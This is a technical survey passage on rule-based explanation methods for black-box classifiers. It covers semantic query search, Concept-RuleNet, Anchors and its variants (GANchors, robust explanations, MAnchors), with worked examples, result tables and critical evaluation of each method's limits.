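Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues turned the idea into a working method in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*. They start with inputs that are each described in a formal vocabulary of concepts, such as "chair", and relations, such as "next to". A separate list contains general facts, for example that every chair is a piece of furniture.

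A database query returns all pictures that fit a pattern, such as "contains a chair next to a table". Normally a person writes the query to find the pictures. Here the method starts with the pictures that the network puts in one class and searches for a query that would return them. If a query returns only pictures from that class, it is a rule without exceptions on this collection.

Let $Q$ be the set of pictures that a query returns and $P$ the set that the network puts in the class. Besides precision, Liartis and colleagues use two scores:

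$$ \text{recall} = \frac{|Q \cap P|}{|P|} \qquad \text{degree} = \frac{|Q \cap P|}{|Q \cup P|}$$

Degree equals 1 only when the query returns exactly the pictures in the class.

### An example with four pictures

Take a network that labels pictures "wolf" or "husky", and four pictures with these descriptions:

| Picture | Description | Network's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wolf, snow, pine | wolf |
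| 2 | wolf, snow, birch | wolf |
| 3 | husky, grass, oak | husky |
| 4 | husky, sofa | husky |

The general facts are that pines, birches and oaks are trees. To explain the label "wolf", the search

1. adds the general facts to the descriptions of pictures 1 and 2, so that each now also contains a tree,
2. turns each description into the most specific query that the picture satisfies, and
3. merges the two queries by keeping what they share, which gives "a wolf, snow and a tree".

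With more wolf pictures, the search would merge the two most similar queries, put the result back in the pool, and repeat until one query covers all the pictures. The queries become more general with each merge, so the early ones tend to have high precision and the late ones high recall.

The next table scores the merged query and, for comparison, four others.

| Query | Pictures returned | Precision | Recall | Degree |
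|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wolf, snow and a tree | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a wolf | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| snow | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a tree | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a pine | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three queries have perfect scores, and nothing in the four pictures favours one over the others. The search returns the longest because merging never drops a condition that the pictures share. Merging also produces long rules in practice. On a table of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the method matched a network on every test case with ten rules that averaged 14.2 conditions. RuleMatrix, an existing rule learner, did the same with seven rules that averaged 1.43.

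Queries can include relations between objects, such as a car along a road. The rules in ERIC and NeSyFOLD can't, because those methods discard position. But a query can't require that something is absent, because Liartis and colleagues assume that annotators may have left out things that are in the image. Their method would therefore never define a bathroom as a room without a refrigerator.

### The cost of the search

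An exact merge pairs every item in one query with every item in the other. It pairs the wolf in picture 1 with both the wolf and the birch in picture 2, even though a wolf and a birch share only the property of being something in the picture. If $n$ pictures have queries with up to $m$ items each, the final query can have $m^n$ items and the running time grows as $m^{2n}$. Pictures 1 and 2 have four items each, counting the picture itself. Ten such pictures could give $4^{10}$ items, about a million, and take on the order of $4^{20}$ steps, about a trillion.

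Exact merging guarantees that the search will find a query that returns exactly the pictures in the class, if one exists. Most of the items in a merged query are redundant, and deleting them after each merge helps a great deal, but no fast method is known for finding the shortest equivalent query. Liartis and colleagues therefore also offer two shortcuts without the guarantee. The first discards any merged query above a size limit $t$, which reduces the running time for $n$ pictures to the order of $n^3 + n^2t^2 + nt^4$, or about three million steps for 100 pictures and a limit of ten. The second pairs each item in one query with at most one item in the other. They could use exact merging for simple artificial scenes, but needed the shortcuts for photographs and handwritten digits.

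The annotations have a cost of their own. Liartis and colleagues would ideally have experts write them, which they concede would be expensive.

### Grey cubes, giraffes and digits

The best evidence for the method comes from CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of pictures of simple solids whose training set is deliberately biased. A picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training pictures the large cube is always grey. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on validation pictures with the same bias. On the test pictures, which lack the bias, it recognised only 118 of the 750 in class 1.

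The search found a rule without exceptions for class 1, and Liartis and colleagues then removed one condition at a time.

| Query | Pictures the network puts in class 1 | Pictures it puts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| the same without "grey" | 108 | 547 |
| the same without the metal object | 93 | 0 |

None of the 547 pictures can contain a large grey cube, because the query in the last row would have returned any that did. So the network rejects hundreds of pictures that have the right shapes in another colour, which is strong evidence that it relies on grey. The metal object was incidental, like the tree in the wolf example. The query without the metal object returns 93 of the 125 pictures in the class, about three quarters, though Liartis and colleagues describe this as almost the entire class.

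Exceptions to a rule can also be informative. The best rule for class 3 requires a small yellow sphere and a large blue sphere. It covers 748 of the 878 pictures that the network puts in that class and has two exceptions, both of which contain a large grey cube.

The photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection annotated with objects and their relations. The network classifies scenes, and Liartis and colleagues picked the two classes it confuses most, "desert sand" and "desert road", and kept the 273 photographs that it put in either class. The best query for "desert road" by degree was "an animal", with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. A more specific query that included a giraffe had no exceptions but covered only 16 photographs. For "desert sand", the best query required a road and a man-made object, such as a vehicle. The network seems to put roads under "sand" and animals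 under "road", and Liartis and colleagues suspect that some of its training pictures had the wrong labels.

This useful discovery came from reading a few queries instead of hundreds of heatmaps. But the collection contains no photographs that the network put in any other class, so the rule "if there is an animal, desert road" can't be applied to a photograph of a cat on a sofa. About half of the 273 photographs are in "desert road", so the precision of 0.72 should be compared with a baseline of 0.51. The query with the highest recall for "desert sand" was "a physical entity", which is true of every photograph.

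A query may also separate the classes by coincidence. Liartis and colleagues warn that a richer vocabulary makes this more likely, and the vocabulary for these photographs has 1,155 concepts and 226 relations. They checked the mushroom rules on separate data, but not the rules for photographs.

For handwritten digits, a program described each picture as a set of lines, each with an angle, a length and a position. The rule for 0 involves six lines and their crossings, and one has to draw it to understand it. The best rule without exceptions for 1 covers only 2 of the 30 pictures the network labels 1, because many other digits also contain a line down the middle. Adding "and no other line" would help, but queries can't express that.

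One rule for the digit 5 covers four pictures, including a 3 that the network mistook for a 5. Liartis and colleagues write that the 3 "is misclassified because it obeys the correct rule". This explanation is circular, since the rule counts as correct only because the network had already labelled all four pictures 5.

### Concepts proposed by a model

Instead of human annotators, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, use vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Their system works in four steps:

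1. A vision-language model looks at a sample of training pictures from each class and lists what it finds, such as colours and shapes.
2. A language model uses the lists and the class name to propose conditions and combines up to three of them into a rule.
3. The language model rates how plausibly each rule implies the class, and the system drops rules with low ratings.
4. For a new picture, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each condition holds.

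A rule's score is the lowest probability among its conditions, and a class takes the score of its best rule. The system then mixes this with the probability that a vision-language model gives the class directly:

$$\text{final score} = (1 - \lambda) \times \text{direct probability} + \lambda \times \text{rule score}$$

In one example, the direct probabilities are 0.48 for a basophil and 0.52 for an eosinophil, both white blood cells. The best rule for basophils scores 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the final score for a basophil is 0.715, so an eosinophil rule would need to score above 0.91 for eosinophil to remain the answer.

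The main baseline is Symbol-LLM, an earlier system that proposes conditions from the class name alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three vision-language models.

| Pictures | Model alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.3 |
| Skin conditions | 17.1 | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| Land use (UC Merced) | 48.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Land use (WHU) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.7 |
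| Species | 57.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

The average gain over Symbol-LLM is about five percentage points. Some of the accuracies are still very low. There are eight kinds of blood cell, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The accuracy of the rules themselves is also hard to judge, because these figures are for the mixture. On the UC Merced satellite pictures, one of the models reached 57.33% with $\lambda = 0.7$ but only 48.00% with $\lambda = 0.9$, which gives the rules nearly all the weight. The rules alone would therefore probably score well below 57%. Sinha and colleagues don't report fidelity, and it would mean little here, because the rules are meant to correct the model's direct answer. They explain only part of the final score, and the rest remains as opaque as before.

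### The effect of looking at pictures

Without pictures, a language model tends to list general facts about the thing a word names. For basophils, Symbol-LLM generated "presence of allergic response", which no photograph of a cell can show. Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of grounding, meaning the use of concepts from training pictures, by adding it to one stage at a time. On UC Merced, accuracy was 48.00% with no grounding. It rose to 49.50% when they grounded the initial conditions, 55.10% when they also grounded the search for further conditions, and 57.33% when they grounded the plausibility ratings as well.

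Most of the gain thus comes from finding better conditions. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. All nine UC Merced results in the main comparison are whole multiples of 1/75, so there may have been as few as 75 test pictures, in which case the nine-point gain would amount to seven pictures.

The final check of each condition doesn't reliably reject conditions that an image can't show. For the class "dense residential", Symbol-LLM proposed "high demand for housing", and the checking model gave conditions of this kind a high probability, although demand isn't visible in a satellite picture. Presumably the model rates demand as likely wherever there are many houses. Such a condition follows from the label, so a rule that uses it is nearly circular.

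Sinha and colleagues recommend specialist models for this check, but their results give little support for that recommendation. They replaced the general models with LLaVA-Med, a medical model, in six comparisons on images of blood cells and skin conditions. Concept-RuleNet's accuracy fell in five of them and rose in one, from 48.74% to 66.33%.

Relations between objects are another weakness. Citing work from 2023, Sinha and colleagues say that vision-language models identify attributes well but relations less well, so they ask the models only for simple visual concepts. A rule can then require a road and some buildings, but the system doesn't look for a road that runs between the buildings. Sinha and colleagues did not test this weakness themselves, and newer models may have less of it. Human annotators can record relations, so the queries in Liartis and colleagues' work can use them.

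### The wolf and the snow

In the example with four pictures, "a wolf" and "snow" had the same perfect scores. This problem also occurs in practice. Pedreschi and colleagues recount an experiment by the developers of LIME in which an accurate classifier told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. If annotators had recorded only the animals in those pictures, a search could have returned "if there is a wolf, wolf" with high fidelity, and no rule could have mentioned the snow.

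When a rule's conditions come from human annotations, their names fit the image because a person looked at it and wrote, for example, "wolf". But nothing connects the annotations to the network's computation, so semantic match, the agreement between a condition and its name, can't show whether the network uses them. In NeSyFOLD, by contrast, the conditions are filters in the network, but their names may be wrong.

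As with insects and the colour green, only pictures that show one feature without the other can reveal which one a network responds to. The table shows what three networks would output for such pictures.

| Picture | Network that uses the animal | Network that uses snow | Network that uses any large white area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | husky | wolf | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | husky | husky |
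| Husky in front of a white garage door | husky | husky | wolf |

The third picture, with the garage door, is needed because "snow" might be the wrong word for what the model responds to. Until someone has tested the model on that picture, Pedreschi and colleagues' phrase "big white zone" is the more careful choice.

Pictures of an animal on an unusual background are rare in ordinary collections, so they barely affect overall fidelity. Suppose a collection has 490 wolves on snow, 490 huskies on grass, 10 huskies on snow and 10 wolves on grass, and the network predicts "wolf" whenever there is snow and "husky" otherwise. The rule "if there is a wolf, predict wolf; otherwise, predict husky" has a fidelity of 98% overall but 0% on the 20 pictures with unusual backgrounds.

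If no pictures show wolves on grass or huskies on snow, a tester can make them by editing a picture of a wolf on snow. The tester first replaces the snow with grass, leaving the animal alone, and sees whether the label changes. The tester then goes back to the original picture and replaces the wolf with a husky, leaving the snow. Both edits are necessary because the network may use both the animal and the background. Editing can leave visible traces that affect the label, so a careful tester would also swap the snow for different snow as a control.

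The grey cube example is convincing because the CLEVR-Hans3 test set already contains cubes of other colours. The giraffe example is less convincing. Liartis and colleagues checked some of the photographs with heatmaps, and several highlighted the animals, but in one the network seemed to respond mostly to dry grass, which giraffes often stand on. Testing the network on photographs of a giraffe on concrete and of an empty savannah would help to separate the effect of the giraffe from that of the grass.

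Liartis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether a classifier uses the terms in their rules, and that "summary of predictions" may be a better name for such rules than "explanation". They argue that short, precise rules on a well-designed collection make it reasonable to assume at least some correlation between the terms and what the classifier uses. That is fair, but a rule could still mention wolves when the classifier relies on snow, because the two are correlated.

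Adding more annotations only partly solves the problem. If the annotators also record the background, "snow" becomes a possible explanation alongside "wolf", but the scores still don't distinguish between them. The extra terms also create more opportunities for coincidental matches. Adding pictures of unusual combinations, such as wolves without snow, lets the scores distinguish between the two explanations without adding terms.

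### What people want from a rule

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical knowledge of AI about twelve forms of explanation, including rules, decision trees, heatmaps and similar examples. In one of four tasks, participants imagined using a bird recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam in which they would have to write down how they recognised a species and how it differs from similar ones. They looked at cards with a mock-up of each form of explanation, then chose, ranked and combined the ones they found useful.

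According to Jin and colleagues, the main strength of rules across the tasks is that they present the logic of a decision much as a person would. The researchers consider rules suitable for learning, writing reports and communicating with others, all of which fit the exam. The main difficulty is balancing completeness against simplicity. Decision trees helped to explain differences between outcomes but contained too much information and were hard to understand. Jin and colleagues recommend trimming both rules and trees, showing the rest on demand and highlighting the parts that apply to the user's own case.

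These findings come from testing the format under favourable conditions. The researchers filled in the cards by hand, so participants never saw a rule like the one about six intersecting lines. Familiar vocabulary probably also matters. Liartis and colleagues cite a study by Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues in which people found decision trees easier to understand when the trees drew on organised background knowledge. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment with 600 people in which additional rules and newly introduced concepts slowed readers down much more than repeated concepts did.

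Even a short rule in familiar words doesn't show where to look in the picture. A student who reads "if the bird has a red patch on its wing" still has to find the patch. A heatmap marks a region but doesn't identify what is in it. If annotations record where each object is, as those in Visual Genome do, a program could combine description and location by outlining the objects that a rule mentions. But because the outline comes from the annotations, it would show where the wolf is even if the network had used only the snow.

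## Rules for single predictions: Anchors on text and images

Most of the methods so far look for rules that cover a whole class of inputs. Someone surprised by a model's answer often wants to know which parts of that one text or image were enough to produce it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a method that finds these parts and states them as a local rule, called an anchor. If a model labels the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor may be the words "not" and "bad". As long as both words stay, the model should almost always answer "positive", however the other words change. The method only submits inputs and records outputs, so it works with any classifier.

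Anchors takes its predicates from the input. For a text, a predicate is the condition that a certain word is present. For an image, a program divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and a predicate is the condition that a certain patch keeps its original pixels. Nobody has to annotate the picture or name a filter. The model may use a different representation, such as word vectors, because the predicates only determine which parts of the input the method keeps unchanged when it alters the rest.

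### Precision and coverage on altered inputs

In the bank example, precision and coverage counted real applicants. Anchors measures both on altered copies of a single input. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $A$ a rule whose predicates all hold of $x$. Write $D$ for the distribution of altered copies and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ for the distribution of those that satisfy the rule. Then

$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big[A(z) = 1\big]$$

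Precision is how often the model repeats its original answer when the rule holds, and coverage is how often the rule holds. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage. Otherwise, it could return a rule that lists every word of the review, which has perfect precision because only the review itself satisfies it.

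Both numbers depend on how the method alters the input. In the paper, the method replaces words with random others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The released program is cruder by default. It replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, independently and with probability one half, as *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out.

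A toy model labels a review "negative" if "not" comes directly before "good" and "positive" otherwise. For the review "The soup was not good", the candidate rules score as follows with the program's default alterations.

| Words in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1 |
| soup | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| not | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| good | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not, good | 1 | 1/4 |
| soup, not, good | 1 | 1/8 |

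The rule "not" has a precision of 1/2 because the model gives the same answer only when "good" is also kept, which happens half the time. Adding "soup" to "not" and "good" does not raise the precision, and it halves the coverage. The anchor is therefore "if the review contains 'not' and 'good', negative".

Each additional word halves the coverage, so the shortest rule has the highest coverage. This kind of coverage doesn't measure how common the words are in real reviews. Lopardo and colleagues therefore count the share of documents in a collection that contain all the words. In their example, 12% of restaurant reviews contain "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", whereas the formula above gives any four-word rule a coverage of 1/16, or about 6%.

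### The search

A review of 50 words has $2^{50}$ possible rules, about $10^{15}$, and the method can only estimate the precision of each from samples. It therefore builds rules one predicate at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which holds of every altered copy.
2. Extend it with each available word or patch in turn.
3. Estimate the precision of every extended rule by querying the model on altered copies, and spend most queries on the rules that are hardest to rank.
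4. Keep the ten most precise rules, extend those, and continue until no extension can beat the coverage of the best anchor found so far.

The third step borrows an algorithm for gamblers who face several slot machines with unknown payouts and want to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. The method accepts a rule only when it has enough samples to satisfy

$$P\big(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

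With $\delta = 0.05$, this means at least 95% confidence that the precision is 0.95 or higher.

Short anchors don't always exist. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from census data, for a person whose predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 57%. The anchor needed nine of the twelve columns because almost any change to the person's data changed the prediction. Such a rule shows that the case is borderline, but it will hardly ever apply to anyone else.

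### The same two words in another review

"Not only cheap but good" also contains "not" and "good". The toy model labels it positive, as a person would, so the rule makes a wrong prediction about the model.

The search could not have found this, because the method keeps the length of the sentence and the position of each word, so it never inserts "only cheap but" between "not" and "good". With those two words fixed, only three others can change, and "not" comes directly before "good" in all eight altered copies. Replacing words with similar ones doesn't help, because "This steak seemed not good" has the same structure.

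Suppose a collection has 100 reviews that contain both "not" and "good". In 70 of them "not" comes directly before "good", and in the other 30 the words stand apart. The rule's precision is 70% on these reviews but 100% on the altered copies, and drawing more altered copies would only confirm the 100%.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that if "not" and "bad" are in a sentence, the model will predict "positive" with a probability of at least $\tau$. This is true for alterations of the original sentence, but the definition guarantees nothing for other sentences, even though the rule's wording suggests that it applies to them too. Applying anchors to other sentences also makes conflicts likely. For example, "The bread was not bad but the soup was not good" satisfies both the anchor for "not bad" and the anchor for "not good", which predict opposite labels. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that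 anchors can conflict but consider this unlikely, partly because of the precision guarantee.

For tables, the method fixes the columns in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real case, so the altered inputs look much more like real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three kinds of model on unseen rows from three tables, but they report no such test on reviews. Average precision on the tables was between 93.4% and 99.7%. A single anchor usually covered few rows (4.8% on average for one model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested), but ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of them.

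A study with 26 students tested anchors on questions about photographs. The students looked at a photograph and predicted how a question-answering system would respond to new questions about it, or could say "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they got 93% of their predictions right for one photograph and 99% for another. After one LIME explanation, they got 58% and 76% right. However, they made predictions for only about 30% of the questions after an anchor, compared with 72% and 54% after a LIME explanation. Much of the benefit of anchors therefore seems to be that people knew when not to guess.

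Anchors can also expose odd behaviour. For one photograph of a dog, a system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture.

### What the text version returns for simple classifiers

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a classifier whose workings are already known. Lopardo and colleagues did this mathematically for an idealised version of Anchors that examines every possible rule and uses its exact precision. Their classifiers use only how often each word occurs. If such a classifier does not use a word, the idealised version never includes that word in an anchor. The actual program sometimes includes such words because it estimates precision from samples.

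Now take a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very" and "good", as one would hope. But suppose the reviewer writes "very" $m$ times. The program treats each occurrence as a separate word, so the rule "good" alone fails only if all $m$ copies disappear:

$$\text{prec}(\textit{good}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

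This is 0.9375 for $m = 4$, just below the threshold of 0.95, and 0.969 for $m = 5$. At $m = 5$, "good" alone therefore becomes an anchor, and it replaces the correct one because it is shorter. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the released program, which usually dropped "very" at the fifth occurrence. A reader would conclude that "good" is enough for a positive label, but the classifier labels "The soup was good" negative. As with "not only cheap but good", the rule fails on a kind of review that the alterations rarely or never produce.

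Their result for linear classifiers is more reassuring. These add up a score for each word, which is a learned coefficient times the number of occurrences times a weight for rarity. With $N$ documents in the collection, of which $N_j$ contain word $j$, the rarity weight is

$$v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in 499 of them has a rarity weight of 1.69, and one found in 9 has a rarity weight of 5.61. Lopardo and colleagues prove, under mild conditions and using an approximation that improves as the number of different words grows, that the anchor contains only words that favour the predicted label. Anchors adds these words in descending order of coefficient times rarity weight until the precision is high enough. If "good" and "superb" have the same coefficient, the rarer "superb" enters first.

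The released program follows this order only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the predicted words by dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews and 0.32 for film reviews from IMDB. When they kept only the reviews on which the classifier was less than 75% confident, the averages rose to 0.82 and 0.59. They explain that a confident classifier gives the same answer even when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold and the program returns one of them more or less at random. For neural networks with 3 to 20 layers, they replaced the coefficients with the network's sensitivity to each word and found similar agreement (0.45 to 0.76).

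Someone who runs the program once on a confidently classified review therefore sees one sufficient set of words out of possibly dozens, with no sign that the others exist.

### Comparison with LIME

LIME also removes words at random and queries the model, but it then fits a linear model to the predictions and gives each word a weight. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies both methods to classifiers with known rules. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive weight, with the highest for "good". Anchors returns only "good", the same explanation it gives for a classifier that checks only for "good".

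This follows from the definition of an anchor, since "good" is sufficient in both cases. But it means an anchor can't serve as a list of what the model uses. The disappearing "very" is a more serious fault. LIME doesn't have it, because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

Lopardo and Garreau also measured how well each method identifies the words that contribute most to a linear classifier's score. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews and 0.22 on IMDB, and LIME did better. The measure favors LIME because Anchors looks for a sufficient set of words rather than the most important ones. Speed is a fairer comparison. Anchors took 34 seconds on average to explain an IMDB review, while LIME took less than one.

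Ribeiro and colleagues developed Anchors to solve a different problem with LIME, which is that readers may not know which other inputs its weights apply to. In a review that contains "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could conclude that "not" is generally a good sign. With the anchor "not" and "bad", the reader at least knows that the explanation doesn't apply to reviews without "bad".

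### Patches of one photograph

Any text either contains "not" or doesn't, so people can apply an anchor for one review to another, even if the result is wrong. An anchor for a photograph applies only to altered copies of that photograph, because its predicates have the form "patch 7 keeps its original pixels". Suppose the anchor consists of patches 4, 7 and 9, which show a beagle's ear, eye and muzzle. In a photograph of a second beagle, the program draws different patches, and patch 7 may be a piece of carpet. Reusing the first photograph's outlines doesn't help, because the second beagle's eye is in a different place.

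Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, call such reuse of patches on unrelated images technically valid but conceptually flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues also list as a limitation that their alterations don't allow explanations to be compared across images. The rules that ERIC and NeSyFOLD build for whole collections avoid this problem, because a filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. With anchors, a person has to look at the highlighted patches and decide what they show, such as "an ear", with the usual risk of choosing the wrong name.

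### Altered images unlike any photograph

To test a rule about some patches of an image, the method has to replace the other patches. In *Nothing Else Matters*, which describes an early version of the method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) kept some patches of a zebra and filled the rest with parts of a random picture. The classifier still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, even when the kept patches did not show a head or four legs. They admit that the altered images "look nothing like real images", but argue that the resulting explanations are more robust than those made with grey or dark patches. In the 2018 paper, the classifier recognised a beagle even when it was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body.

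These results do show something about the classifier, since a person would consider legs an important part of a beagle. But the classifier learned from ordinary photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect sensible predictions on a collage. If it fails on a collage of beagle patches and a coral reef, the missing patches may have been essential to recognising the dog, or the reef may have contained something that the classifier recognises more strongly. Precision counts both as failures, so an anchor can include patches that matter only when there is a reef around them.

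### The choice of patches and fill colour

Filling the gaps with a plain colour avoids the reef but introduces other difficulties. LIME fills each patch with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach tried this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 patches and hid all but one:

| Fill | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 84% |
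| average colour of each patch | 78% |
| a random colour for each patch | 56% |
| black | 15% |

Filling the patches with their average colours turns the picture into a mosaic in which the dog is still recognisable. Random colours preserve the outlines between patches, which were quite revealing in this photograph. Black hides the average colours and these outlines, but the border between the black area and the remaining patch stays visible.

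Sokol and Flach then repeated the test on many photographs from ImageNet, dividing them into 5 to 40 patches and hiding random selections of patches. Filling each hidden patch with its average colour removed much less information than any other fill, and the difference grew with the number of patches, because a small patch tends to have a nearly uniform colour. The other fills, including random colours, gave almost the same results as each other at every number of patches, so the visible outlines seem to matter less in general than they did for the dog.

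These tests concern how LIME hides patches, but they also apply to anchors. If the fill leaves the dog recognisable, a rule with a single patch can reach a precision of 0.95 even if that patch shows only grass. Sokol and Flach also use their results to question conclusions that LIME's developers drew about snow in the background of a picture, because a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks a lot like snow.

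They recommend a single fill colour, but which colour is neutral is still an open question. Blue, for example, may favour labels that go with sky or water. They also warn that patches drawn along edges may not match anything meaningful to a person, and suggest outlining whole objects instead, by hand if necessary.

### Filling the gaps with a generator

David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, fill the gaps with plausible content. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image that resembles its training pictures. For a given rule, their program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the generated image nearly matches the original on the patches in the rule. It then pastes the original patches over the generated image:

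$$y = (1 - M)\,G(z) + M x, \qquad \text{where } \lVert M x - M\,G(z) \rVert < \xi$$

The mask $M$ is 1 on the patches in the rule and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is the largest mismatch allowed. Different starting numbers lead to different completions, so the program can produce many altered copies.

David and colleagues tested this on one handwritten digit of each kind, divided into 15 patches, with three runs per digit.

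| How the gaps are filled | Precision | Patches in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of random pictures | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Generator | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| Generator with a learned starting point | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

Anchors found with the generator are less than half as long as those found by pasting in random pictures. The precision figures don't show that they are better, because each method measures precision on its own altered copies, and plausible digits are easier to classify than collages. The fastest version of the generator takes about 20 times as long as pasting in random pictures. An earlier version took 35 minutes per digit, even though it generated images in batches to save time.

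David and colleagues explained a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The anchors were the mouth, the lower face or both, which makes sense. They chose faces because the best ImageNet generators at the time had to be given the class in advance, and it was hard to make their output match the patches while picking classes at random. Better generators would make this easier, but they wouldn't remove another difficulty that David and colleagues point out. If the rule keeps a curve that occurs only in handwritten 2s, the generator completes it to a 2 every time, and the classifier outputs "2". The curve then has perfect precision even if the classifier uses only the base of the digit.

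A realistic fill can't separate what the classifier uses from what usually accompanies it, as with the wolves and the snow. Filling the gap with a random picture breaks such correlations, which is an advantage for finding out which pixels the classifier relies on. But it also makes the image unnatural, so the realistic fill is better for predicting the classifier's answers on ordinary photographs.

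### Rules with a guarantee

A precision of 0.95 still allows the model to change its answer on one altered copy in twenty. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, allow no exceptions. For a text $t$, a set of words $E$ is a robust explanation if

$$f(t') = f(t) \quad \text{for every } t' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$ contains every version of the text that keeps the words in $E$ and changes the others within set limits. Neural networks represent words as points in a space where similar words tend to lie close together. For each word outside $E$, the method finds its $k$ nearest neighbours, draws the smallest box around them, and lets the word move anywhere in the box. Programs for verifying neural networks then either prove that the label can't change or produce a counterexample. The method returns the shortest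 robust explanation, or the cheapest if some words cost more than others.

La Malfa and colleagues checked how many ordinary anchors meet this standard. Their networks classified film reviews (SST) and tweets as positive or negative.

| Network and texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that are robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
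| Convolutional, reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The contrast is partly a matter of definition. Precision is an average over samples, whereas a single bad point makes a rule non-robust. A box also contains many points that don't correspond to any word. If two neighbours have the coordinates (1, 4) and (3, 2), the box includes (3, 4), where there may be no word. A failure therefore doesn't prove that some real sentence breaks the rule. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was never designed to give such guarantees. Their method can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust.

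The guarantee can also help detect bias and diagnose errors. If every robust explanation of a film review has to include the director's name, the label depends on the name, which La Malfa and colleagues count as bias. They also examined a network that labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative. They conclude that the network took "not" as a sign of a negative review and failed to recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation.

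The algorithms can take exponential time, and some runs hit the two-hour limit even though the networks were small. They had at most about 20,000 parameters, represented each word with only five numbers, and took at most 100 words as input. Allowing larger changes to the words also makes the explanations longer. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", allowing even fairly small changes to the other words left no robust explanation shorter than the whole review.

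For "The soup was not good", a robust explanation consisting of "not" and "good" would guarantee that the prediction stays the same when nearby words replace "the", "soup" and "was". The guarantee wouldn't cover "not only cheap but good", because it applies only when "not" and "good" keep their positions and no new words come between them.

### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors is slow on large models because it has to query the model for every altered copy. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds it up by storing unfinished rules from earlier explanations. Suppose the program has already explained "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" with the word "best" and now receives "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". It finds the stored review, replaces "best" with the most similar word in the new sentence, "nice", and continues the search from there instead of starting with an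 empty rule. If it has stored nothing similar, it runs the ordinary search and saves an intermediate result.

On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this made explanations 8.74 times faster and reduced the number of samples by 87%. That model has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, so Anchors remains usable on models far too large for guarantees of this kind.

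For photographs, the program replaces each stored patch with the most similar patch in the new picture, so it can match a cat's ears in one photograph to the ears in another. This partly carries a rule over, but the program only starts with the matched patches. It tests them on altered copies of the new photograph and adds more until the precision is high enough, so the result is again a rule about one photograph. Precision is defined as before, so the faster search would still accept "not" and "good" for the soup review.

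Catching that error requires real reviews. One could collect reviews that contain both words, run the model on them and count how often it predicts "negative". This needs no more access to the model than Anchors already has. If the model rarely predicts "negative", the rule needs a better predicate, such as the phrase pattern "'not' comes directly before 'good'" instead of a list of words.

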